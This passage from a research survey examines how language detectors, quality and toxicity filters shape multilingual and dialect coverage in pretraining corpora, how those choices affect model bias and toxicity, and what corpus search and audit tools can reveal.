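At GlotLID's false-positive rate of 0.006%, the corpus for a language found on one page in a million would be about 98% wrong. The low rate also doesn't show that GlotLID is more accurate on rare languages, because a detector with more labels can have a lower rate per language without making fewer errors. If a detector mislabels 10% of lines and the errors spread evenly over 1,350 wrong labels, each language wrongly receives about 0.007% of the other lines, compared with 0.13% if they spread over 75.

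A large language model is expensive and does not solve the problem either. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 on the widely supported languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5, but only 66.6 on the African languages, where GlotLID scored 90.6.

The new test may exaggerate the fall in accuracy. It gives every language equal weight, even though Polish has only one line and Ukrainian has two. If a detector labelled the Polish line correctly but mislabelled nine of the other 373,229 lines as Polish, its score for Polish would be 18. Some lines also have a general label such as "Arabic", and the automatic matching can fail to accept a compatible label such as "Standard Arabic".

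The test probably also overstates how well detectors work. Volunteers could not search random web pages for a rare language, so the team picked pages for them using three detectors and a corpus that already existed. Text that those tools never recognise could not enter the test. Some volunteers ran out of pages to label because the tools had found so few.

### Why do so many small corpora consist of scripture?

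Language detectors learn to recognise a language from the character sequences in sample text. For many languages, the only sizeable sample available is a translation of the Bible, so the detector associates the language with biblical names, religious vocabulary and a formal, often dated style. A web page with a football report full of loanwords and foreign surnames therefore matches less closely than one with a psalm in the same language, and it gets a lower score or another language's label.

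If half of a language's pages were religious, and the detector accepted 90% of those and 30% of the rest, the resulting corpus would be 75% religious.

*FineWeb2* used the language detector GlotLID to produce corpora for 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The paper attributes this to both the narrow range of text used to train the detector and the shortage of other text online in these languages. Its counts cannot show how much each contributes, because nobody has seen the pages that the detector missed.

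The same shortage makes the tests less reliable. GlotLID scores 93.0 on Bible translations, but for many languages its training data also included Bible text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently measure accuracy meaningfully for the smallest languages.

### How FineWeb2 fits its rules to each language

Earlier multilingual corpora mostly applied one set of rules to every language. For instance, mC4 kept a page only if its language detector gave a confidence score of at least 70%, whatever the language. Hugging Face and its academic partners designed FineWeb2's pipeline to calculate the settings for each language automatically.

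The detector's threshold comes from the spread of its confidence scores on pages that it assigned to the language:

threshold = median − standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

Each language's threshold is its median minus one standard deviation, with a lower limit of 0.3. A language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 gets a threshold of 0.85, while one with a median of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30 gets 0.3 instead of 0.20. The team chose this formula after training small models on text filtered at different thresholds. The Arabic and Russian models did best with thresholds above 0.8, and the Swahili models did best with one around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili.

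Many rules depend on word counts, so the team collected word-splitting programs for the languages that have one. They assigned each of the other languages the program of a related language, so Sicilian text is split with the Italian program.

The team then had to translate the English limits. It compared five methods by training 207 small models and chose a different one for each family of rules:

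- For the Gopher rules on word length, symbols and the like, it worked out what share of text the English limit removes in English. It then set each language's limit to remove the same share of that language's Wikipedia.
- For the rules on repetition, it placed the limit as many standard deviations from the language's average as the English limit is from the English average.
- For the rules that came from the original FineWeb, it chose the limit that removes 10% of the language's Wikipedia.

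These methods avoid absurd results, such as rejecting Chinese pages because their words are short. But two of them use Wikipedia as the standard for normal writing. For languages without a Wikipedia, the team used GlotLID's training text, which for many of these languages is mostly religious. Limits based on religious text could work poorly for chat or news.

To catch documents assigned to the wrong language, the team listed words that are common in each language and rare in others. In roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words. For those languages, the pipeline dropped the documents with no listed words unless the web address suggested the right language. When people checked three smaller languages, the share of pages in the right language had risen by up to almost 30%.

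A last step repeats some documents in training, up to ten times, depending on how many copies the crawl contained. The pipeline groups documents by number of copies and gives the highest weight to the group that passed the filters most often. In French, pages with no copies failed more often than average, so they appear only once. Repeating documents this way raised test scores, but it could also reduce a small community's site to a smaller share of the training data if nobody else has copied its pages.

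In tests on 14 languages, FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11. The pattern held for the five languages that the team had not used to design the pipeline. In some languages, a corpus that specialists had designed by hand still did better. The 14 languages included Swahili and Telugu but no very small ones, and the tests did not measure bias or diversity.

Specialists in one language can replace rules borrowed from English with their own. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) tried two sets of English-derived rules on Portuguese pages. Gopher's rules removed about 20%, and a selection of C4's removed about 43%. The researchers also trained Portuguese classifiers for educational, scientific and toxic text, partly because FineWeb2 has no educational scores.

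*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hindi corpus of about 90 billion tokens, built with an adapted version of the FineWeb2 pipeline. Each web page had to pass two language detectors in turn, which reduces false matches but loses any Hindi page that either detector fails to recognise. A small model trained on the corpus beat multilingual models of similar size on Hindi tests.

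### What a Somali speaker found

Somali has about 25 million speakers, far fewer than Portuguese or Hindi, and far fewer people build corpora for it. For *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026), a Somali speaker working alone on a laptop, examined the Somali part of HPLT v2, a large multilingual corpus that its publishers had already cleaned. Of the 966,507 Somali documents, 17.3% were exact duplicates. After duplicates and very short texts were removed, 56.1% of the remaining documents contained garbled characters that software could repair. A further 10.7% were near-copies.

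These defects vary in importance. A document counted as garbled if the software repaired even one character, which might be a misprinted apostrophe. The duplicates are more serious, because they make a small corpus look larger than it is.

Dahir also tested three detectors on 200 short texts, 40 of them Somali. The 176-language version of fastText recognised 3 of the 40, and GlotLID recognised 29. GlotLID assigned the other 11 to languages such as Fulfulde, Wolof and Kinyarwanda, which share little with Somali except the Latin alphabet. An older program, langdetect, did best, although with so few texts its lead over GlotLID could be due to chance. Dahir was the only person to label the texts.

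GlotLID labelled none of the roughly one million documents that passed the language check as Maay Maay, a variety spoken in southern Somalia. People seldom write it online, and the detector may not recognise it when they do. The check cannot have removed much, since it dropped only about 2,200 documents, most of them English. If Maay Maay pages existed, they were probably lost earlier, when the upstream corpora were built.

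A filter built by a speaker of the language can also go wrong. Dahir scored documents by how many of their five-character sequences also occur in longer Somali Wikipedia articles, and dropped the lowest-scoring 15%. This removed 21% of the Wikipedia articles but only 6% of the documents from CC100, another web corpus. Dahir acknowledges that the filter also penalises news with many Somali names. No one has compared the filter with readers' judgements on a large scale, though all 20 documents in a random sample of the finished corpus were well-formed Somali.

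### Can a quality classifier judge a language it has not learned?

Quality classifiers need examples of good text, and many languages have too few. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* describes an attempt to use examples from other languages instead. An embedding model converts passages in about 100 languages into numbers, which are similar when the passages have similar meanings, even across languages. A small classifier learns from these numbers to separate good examples, such as exam questions, conversations with chatbots and answers based on Wikipedia, from random web pages. Because the classifier's only input is these numbers, developers can also apply it to languages missing from its training examples.

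The researchers filtered French text with several such classifiers, kept the top 10%, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection. The scores are averages over eight French tests.

| Classifier's training languages | Average score |
|---|---|
| No classifier | 39.5% |
| French | 40.9% |
| Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan | 40.6% |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 41.5% |

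A classifier trained only on Nordic languages scored 0.6 points higher on French than one trained on French. This lead means little, because a different random sample of training examples can shift the French result by 0.8 points. A classifier trained on many languages beat the single-language one by 1.0 points in Spanish and 0.5 points in Chinese.

The paper offers two explanations. The classifier may have learned something general about coherent, informative text, or it may have learned to recognise the layout of Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer sets, which is similar in every language. If it learned the layout, developers who apply the classifier to a new language would also be favouring documents with that layout.

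The best threshold varied between languages. With the multilingual classifier, keeping 15% of the text instead of 10% raised the French score from 40.6% to 42.1%. For Arabic, which has less text, keeping 56% worked best. A developer who copied the strict English threshold would have discarded useful text in both languages.

The researchers hope that the method will help under-represented languages, but they trained models only in French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. The method would be much harder to apply to a language missing from the embedding model's training text, since passages in that language might not get meaningful numbers.

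### Does it pay to curate each language separately?

The strongest evidence for separate curation comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the result. For *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, the company trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. It then tested the models in the other language on school and university questions and reading comprehension.

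Improving only the English half raised these scores by an average of 3.9% relative to the uncurated baseline. Improving both halves, with a separate pipeline for each language, raised them by 16.9%. A baseline score of 40% would rise to about 41.6% in the first case and 46.8% in the second. Better text in the other language also raised English scores, by 1.2% on average.

The "uncurated" text was a random sample of FineWeb2, which had already been through the automatic adaptation described above. The gain is therefore evidence that more work on each language helps even after good general filtering. But DatologyAI's curation both selects text and rewrites it with language models, so better selection may account for only part of the gain.

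The company then did larger training runs on a trillion tokens, with 7.75% in the 13 languages, or about 6 billion tokens for each. The models matched or beat other open models trained with four to ten times as much compute. This suggests that a small share of multilingual text can be effective if the text is good.

The 13 languages were Russian, Chinese, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Portuguese, Indonesian, Arabic, Vietnamese, Korean, Hindi and Bengali. All have at least tens of millions of speakers, and none originated in sub-Saharan Africa. Bengali had the fewest documents of the 13, with 15.2 million in FineWeb2. Only 203 of FineWeb2's 1,868 corpora have at least 10,000 documents.

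There are good reasons to doubt that the result extends to the languages left out. Better English text helped languages less the further they were from English, and Bengali did not benefit at all. Translating high-scoring English pages into Hindi, Bengali and Arabic helped, but curating native text in those languages helped more. Most languages do not have 6 billion tokens of native text. Dahir's finished Somali corpus has about 300 million, so a developer would have to repeat it about 20 times to give Somali the same allocation, and repetition starts to help less after about four passes.

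## Does the make-up of the corpus change the model?

Missing text harms people only if the model behaves differently without it. To test whether it does, researchers train otherwise similar models on differently filtered text and compare them. Training is expensive, so the main experiments use models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers measure several things that can change independently: how well a model predicts a group's language, how abusive or stereotyped its output is, and how well it does general tasks.

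### Predicting a group's language

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each. They trained one on C4 and the other three on versions of C4 that excluded documents Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. They then measured each model's loss, the natural logarithm of its perplexity, on held-out C4 documents. A higher loss means worse predictions.

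| Training text | Documents kept | Loss on the least toxic documents | Loss on the most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The strictest filter raised perplexity by 19% on the least toxic documents and by almost 150% on the most toxic. The mildest filter alone caused most of the increase on the most toxic documents. A shortage of training text can't explain this, because that filter barely changed the model's loss on the least toxic documents.

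Predicting abuse badly may not matter much, but Perspective also gives high scores to harmless text about minorities. The team therefore tested the models on Wikipedia sentences about people. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering created a gap by raising the loss more for sentences about the women. It also raised the loss more for sentences about ethnic minorities than for those about European Americans. The largest increase was for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best, so this gap was also new.

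The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in AAL and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English, so its perplexity was already more than twice as high on AAL. Filtering widened this gap by increasing the loss more on AAL than on White-aligned English.

Loss can also miss severe bias, as Welbl and colleagues show with a system that checks finished texts and throws most of the unwanted ones away. If it lets an unwanted text through with probability ε, its loss per token on a document of *n* tokens rises by at most

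−ln ε / n

Suppose the system treats every text about women as unwanted and lets through only one in 100 million. The loss on a 1,000-token document would rise by no more than 0.018, even though the system would hardly ever write about women. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't show that a model is fair.

### Queer slang and the quality score

More recent evidence concerns queer slang. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing such slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, and had 33 volunteers check a sample. They then tested 1-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on 25 different corpora. Their measure was bits per byte, which adjusts for the length of the text and does not depend on the tokenizer:

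bits per byte = −ln P(text) / (B × ln 2)

Here P(text) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text and B is the text's length in bytes. As with loss, lower is better.

The models predicted slang from African-American and Latin American communities worse than slang with no particular ethnic origin, whichever corpus they were trained on. They also did badly on drag and nonbinary slang. Models trained on mixes that included Common Crawl text generally did better than those trained on mixes with FineWeb, but the mixes differ in too many ways to show that FineWeb's filters were responsible.

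In an appendix, Veloso and colleagues examined filtering more directly, using the model trained on Dolma. For each slang term with at least ten examples, they compared the model's bits per byte (BPB) with the scores that Dolma's quality and toxicity filters gave to the sentences. The quality score correlated negatively with BPB. Lower BPB means better predictions, so the model did worse on terms whose sentences the filter scored as low quality. At one point they mistakenly describe the removal of low-quality examples as "leading to a lower BPB", but the correlation does fit their conclusion that quality filters may be the reason models handle queer slang badly.

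The toxicity score did not correlate significantly with the model's predictions. This is a little surprising, since Dolma's toxicity classifier wrongly flagged 7.8% of the sentences.

The correlation is weak evidence of causation. An unusual word could both lower a sentence's quality score and be hard to predict, even if the filter had never removed anything. Establishing the cause would require training one model with the low-scoring text and another without it. In the closest comparison, by Penedo and colleagues, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Reddit posts worse than one trained on all of FineWeb. This result supports the same conclusion for informal writing in general, but the comparison did not examine any particular group.

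### Toxic output and the recognition of toxicity

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections from C4 and the Pile. For some, they removed the documents that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. For one, they instead removed the least toxic documents. They measured how often each model's output was toxic. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further on examples of a task) and tested how well the models recognised hateful text and answered questions. The table gives the results for C4, relative to the model trained on all of it.

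| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Stricter filters made the models less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity. With the strictest filter, recognition fell by 1–2% on two of the four test sets and by 8–10% on the other two, which consist of examples written to fool classifiers. A company that used such a model to moderate comments would probably still catch crude insults but miss more disguised ones.

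C4's word blocklist reduced toxic output by 25.6%, about as much as the classifier did, but it removed 21% of the text, compared with the classifier's 14%.

Longpre and colleagues point out that the filtered models had less text to learn from, which might account for some of the losses, but it can't account for all of them. One of their quality filters removed 54% of C4, yet recognition of toxicity improved by 1.8%. (The caption to these results describes a decrease, but the figures show an increase.) The same filter also raised toxic output by 9.6%. Books may be part of the reason, since they score highly for quality and contain a lot of profanity and sex. But removing the *highest*-quality text raised toxic output by about as much, so books can't be the whole explanation. The team trained only one model for each setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

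Both this study and DeepMind's used Perspective to filter the training text and again to judge the output. That could exaggerate the benefit, because a model might just learn to avoid words that Perspective scores as toxic. Welbl and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the output as well, and these raters also found it less toxic when the training text had been filtered.

After filtering, Perspective still rated the output from AAL prompts as more toxic than the output from White-aligned English prompts, but human raters found similar levels for the two dialects. With the strictest filter, the chance that Perspective would rate at least one of 25 continuations as toxic fell from 72% to 22% for tweets in AAL and from 59% to 14% for tweets in White-aligned English. In a separate test with web text as prompts, 30% of the filtered model's outputs that Perspective still rated as toxic contained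 the word "gay", compared with 4% for the unfiltered model. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged about a third of them to be false alarms and another third unclear.

### Stereotypes

A model that avoids insults can still assume that nurses are women. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), researchers at Cambridge tested whether toxic text contributes to stereotypes of this kind. BabyLMs are small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have heard. The one used here takes about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, so the team could retrain it for each experiment.

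Classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. The team trained a model on the full corpus and compared it with three others:

| Change to the corpus | Measured bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
| Drop as many harmless sentences | Fell by less | Slightly lower |
| Have Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

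The bias score comes from two tests that pair a stereotyped sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype. It is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. The performance score covers grammar and basic knowledge of the world.

Better language models tend to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine BabyLMs, so a filter could appear to reduce bias just by making the model worse. But dropping harmless sentences (second row) damaged performance about as much as dropping toxic ones and did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic sentences themselves must have added to the stereotypes. Rewriting helped less than deletion, possibly because Llama's rewrites added its biases to the corpus.

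The corpus's gender balance also affected the model. When Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that mentioned a gender, bias fell clearly. Adding the same number of random duplicates reduced it only slightly. They repeated the gender-balancing experiment with four random seeds and got similar results, whereas the toxicity comparison appears to rest on single runs.

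A model with fewer stereotypes about a group does not necessarily understand that group's language better. Across the 25 models in the *SLAyiNG* study, those that predicted queer slang better tended to show more bias against queer people on the WinoQueer test. The correlation was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.67 to 0.07), which was not statistically significant. It is negative because prediction was measured in bits, and fewer bits mean better predictions. Veloso and colleagues suggest that corpora with more queer slang also contain more hostile text about queer people, or more text by outsiders. If so, deleting the hostile text may make a model less biased against queer people but worse at understanding them.

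### General ability

A filter's effect on a model's general ability depends on what it removes. With DeepMind's strictest toxicity filter, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The model's average loss rose to roughly that of a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. But that filter discarded 78% of the documents, and few developers would remove that much to reduce toxicity.

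Quality filters usually improve the model. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 raised question-answering scores by 2.5% on average, and the model still did better than the unfiltered one when the filter removed more than half the text. The one exception was questions about books, where every quality filter made the model worse, by 2.2% to 6.7%.

The same team removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time. Question-answering scores fell by 2.7% without books, which supplied 7% of the text, but rose by 0.2% without academic papers, which supplied 13%. A source's effect on these scores evidently depends on more than its size, and a small group's writing might have almost no effect on them.

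### What can later training repair?

Because developers train a model further before they release it, some effects of the corpus might disappear before anyone uses the model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that developers should plan the two stages together, and that some toxic text in the corpus makes the later stage work better. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25%. The corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the team trained two models on each. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic:

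- a written instruction to be respectful;
- supervised fine-tuning on example answers;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers;
- steering, which finds the direction in the model's internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes.

Each cell below gives the result for the model trained on C4 alone, then for the one trained with 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two standard sets of prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if the treatment damages the model.

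| Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
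| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, which agrees with the earlier studies. After every treatment it was the less toxic of the two, by a small margin with supervised fine-tuning and a large one with DPO.

The proposed explanation is geometric. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other:

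entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts *j*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1. If two directions have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the other concept, which might be anger or medicine. With an overlap of 0.4, the side effect is only 4 units. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, a rare pattern became less entangled as the team added more examples of it. The evidence from the full-sized models is more modest. Simple classifiers that detect toxicity from the model's internal activity were on average only about one percentage point more accurate with 4chan in the corpus, although the best ones improved more.

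Some of the mixed model's advantage under steering disappears when the comparison accounts for how much steering damages each model. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the mixed one led to similar losses (2.88 and 2.85). At those settings, the mixed model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the mixed model was less toxic on both sets than the clean model was with medium steering, and its loss was lower. The team also reports that, under strong steering, attacks designed to provoke harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time against the mixed model and 46% against the clean one, though with 200 prompts that difference could be due to chance.

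This result and the BabyLM experiment could both be right, because the Cambridge team measured stereotypes straight after pretraining, while Li and colleagues measured abuse after further treatment. Adding 4chan posts might produce a model that is easy to stop from swearing but more prejudiced, and neither study tested for that combination. The 4chan experiment also does not show that filters should spare minority writing, since hostile posts about minorities are a poor substitute for text by them.

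Later training can also make a model work less well for a group. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that detoxifying models after pretraining, for instance by fine-tuning them on non-toxic text, made them worse at understanding and continuing text in AAL. It attributes this to biased labels in the data used to define toxicity. A model could therefore handle a dialect poorly both because a filter removed the dialect from the corpus and because developers later detoxified the model.

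Further training on a group's own language looks more promising. When Veloso and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 2,700 of their sentences, its bits per byte on the rest fell from 1.61 to 1.34. Many slang terms probably appeared in both sets, so the model may not have learned much about terms it hadn't seen.

The paper also reports less bias on WinoQueer for every group. This claim calls for caution because the team chose, from five training settings, the one that improved most on these same two tests. On WinoQueer, as on the other paired tests, a score of 50 means no preference. The chosen model's average of 51 is close to that, but it combines scores of 23 for gay people and 88 for nonbinary people.

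Fine-tuning cannot fully make up for a mismatched pretraining corpus. The clearest evidence concerns the age of the text. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned them on examples from particular years. Even with examples from the right year, a model did worse if its pretraining text was older or newer than the test. The penalty averaged 0.4 points for each year of mismatch. Fine-tuning examples from the wrong time had a larger effect, 2.8 points per year. Fine-tuning probably cannot fully make up for a missing dialect either, though none of these studies tested this.

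### Do the results carry over to large models?

Trhlik and colleagues checked their small model against BERT by applying six bias-reduction techniques to both. The resulting changes in bias and performance had a correlation of 0.98 between the two models. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the method uses the weighted combination of changes that agrees best, which raises the correlation when few techniques are compared. All six techniques also act on a model that has already been trained, so the check did not cover changes to the corpus. And BERT fills in missing words, whereas current chatbots write whole texts. The team recommends using BabyLMs to find promising methods, which others should then confirm on larger models.

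Model size could strengthen or weaken these effects. The age of the corpus mattered more to bigger models. A one-year mismatch lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 0.4 points on average, but a 20-million-parameter model's by less than 0.1. On queer slang, by contrast, models improved steadily between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, and their results on nonbinary slang partly caught up with the rest.

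A corpus of 15 trillion words is also 150,000 times the size of the BabyLM corpus, so a dialect with a tiny share of it could still supply more text than the entire BabyLM corpus. Large models may therefore handle a dialect with a small share better than these experiments suggest, as long as the filters leave some of the dialect in.

A larger model does not make up for text missing from its training data. DeepMind's strictly filtered model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicted the least toxic documents better than an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters (a loss of 2.47 against 2.55). But the smaller model was much better at predicting the documents that Perspective rated most toxic (2.91 against 3.52).

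## What can audits of a corpus show, and what do they miss?

Software can report within seconds how often a phrase occurs in a corpus or which websites supplied the most pages. A fairness audit also requires the auditor to decide which documents to associate with a group, and to compare the pages that went into a filter with the pages it kept.

### Searching a corpus

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a public search engine for the BigScience corpus. Its fuzzy search ranks passages by the words they share with a query, so people can search for a topic without knowing the exact wording. Its exact search finds every occurrence of a given string. The tool shows at most 128 words at a time, which stops people from reassembling text that BigScience is not allowed to distribute. Users can also flag passages that infringe their privacy or copyright.

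Piktus and colleagues searched BLOOM's training corpus to investigate a known bias. GPT-3 had continued the prompt "Two Muslims walked into" with violence 66% of the time, and 4 of 10 continuations from BLOOM mentioned guns or death. In the search results for "Two Muslims", many passages from OSCAR, the crawled part of the corpus, mentioned violence or terrorism. Passages from Wikipedia, academic papers and websites that participants nominated were more varied. The crawl is therefore a likely source of the association, although the team gives no counts of these passages and ten continuations is a very small sample.

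A program that read the whole corpus for every query would be far too slow. Exact search relies instead on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For a corpus consisting only of "she be working and he be working late", the list looks like this:

| Row | Starts at word | Text from that word on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and he be working late |
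| 2 | 2 | be working and he be working late |
| 3 | 6 | be working late |
| 4 | 5 | he be working late |
| 5 | 8 | late |
| 6 | 1 | she be working and he be working late |
| 7 | 3 | working and he be working late |
| 8 | 7 | working late |

To count "be working", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with those words. These are rows 2 and 3, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 2 and 6. Each comparison halves the number of rows left to search, so finding the first or last match takes about 40 comparisons even in a list with a trillion rows.

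*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built such lists for corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. Counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index needs 7 bytes per token, so an index for a 20-trillion-token corpus would take up 140 terabytes.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text by compressing it and storing only every 32nd position. The program computes the other positions as needed, which slows searches, but most still take seconds. The team indexed 46 terabytes of text and estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 days on one machine or 19 hours on 1,500.

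Writing a query that finds a group's text is therefore now a bigger obstacle than computing cost. For example, "be working" can contain the habitual "be" of African American Language, but it also occurs in "she will be working tomorrow".

### Counting, tracing and documenting

*What's In My Big Data?* combines search with counts over whole corpora. Its sixteen analyses include document length, web domains, duplicates and personal information, so people can compare ten corpora on the same measures. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. In OSCAR, one notice telling visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times.

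Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, start from a model's answer and look for matching training text. Their system works in four main steps:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual of these, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage.
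4. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the conversation.

For one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, users can search 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for text that matches the model's answer, which takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. When one answer included the words "was built for the 1962 World Fair" about the Space Needle, a user could open pages containing those words and judge whether the pages were reliable.

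Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer. A model could also learn a stereotype from thousands of pages that share no long phrase with its output. Rewording also makes a source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in pieces of computer code and trying to trace the code to its source. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. If a developer had a language model rewrite web pages before training, as NVIDIA did, a trace would tend to lead to the rewritten version rather than to the original author.

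None of these tools can find a page that a filter has deleted, so an auditor needs to compare the data before and after filtering. Xu and colleagues made DCLM's filtered corpus and three raw crawls searchable, but the crawls date from 2025, after DCLM had published its corpus. Any difference could therefore reflect changes in the web as well as the filter.

A datasheet is a standard questionnaire in which the makers of a dataset describe its purpose, sources and processing. It could record what the filters removed, but the usual questions suit smaller, labelled datasets better. *What's In My Big Data?* cites the questions of whether each item has a label and who the annotators were, and calls for documentation designed for pretraining corpora.

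### FineWeb-CLaR and the regions of the web

Most corpora record a page's language but not its region, so English pages from Nigeria and Canada are grouped together. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2, using only its web address.

They first sampled Common Crawl records from 2008 to 2026 and looked for signs that linked each site to a country, such as an address ending in .fr or the language settings in its pages. This gave them a table of 1.3 million entries for websites and sections of websites. For each document, the software then tries the following in order:

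1. an explicit setting in the address, such as "country=ca";
2. a match in the table;
3. a country code elsewhere in the address;
4. the country ending, except for those such as .tv and .ai that sites often use for other reasons.

Only 25.6% of documents received a label. The table supplied labels for 15.0%, and the weaker signs in steps 3 and 4 supplied most of the rest. Coverage was lowest for English, probably because so many English sites use .com. The published totals imply that the method labelled about 19% of English documents and 58% of those in other languages. Yet regional labels would often be most useful for English documents.

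The number of labelled documents differs more than a hundredfold between regions. Among combinations of language and country, British English has 1.33 billion documents and Chichewa from Malawi has 546. In 34% of the 5,954 combinations studied more closely, a single web domain supplied more than half the documents. In 83 combinations, one domain supplied all of them, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations. Some of the text counted for a country may therefore not have been written by anyone there.

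Auditing only a sample of a corpus can mislead. An earlier version of the audit included only about one in fifty of the English documents, and the Caribbean appeared to lack both text and benchmarks on a range of cultural topics. With the full corpus, the number of English documents from the Caribbean rose from 1.4 million to 66.5 million, and these apparent gaps disappeared.

### How far can the regional labels be trusted?

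Nobody has a reliable record of where billions of pages come from, so Al Ghussin and colleagues compared their labels with the location of each page's server and with the page's declared locale, a code such as "en-GB" that gives its language and country. They tested 1,000 addresses at each level of confidence.

| Result of the comparison | High-confidence labels | Medium | Low | Weak signs only |
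|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matches server | 21.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% | 37.8% |
| Label matches locale | 41.4% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| All three agree | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| All three differ | 14.4% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 33.2% |

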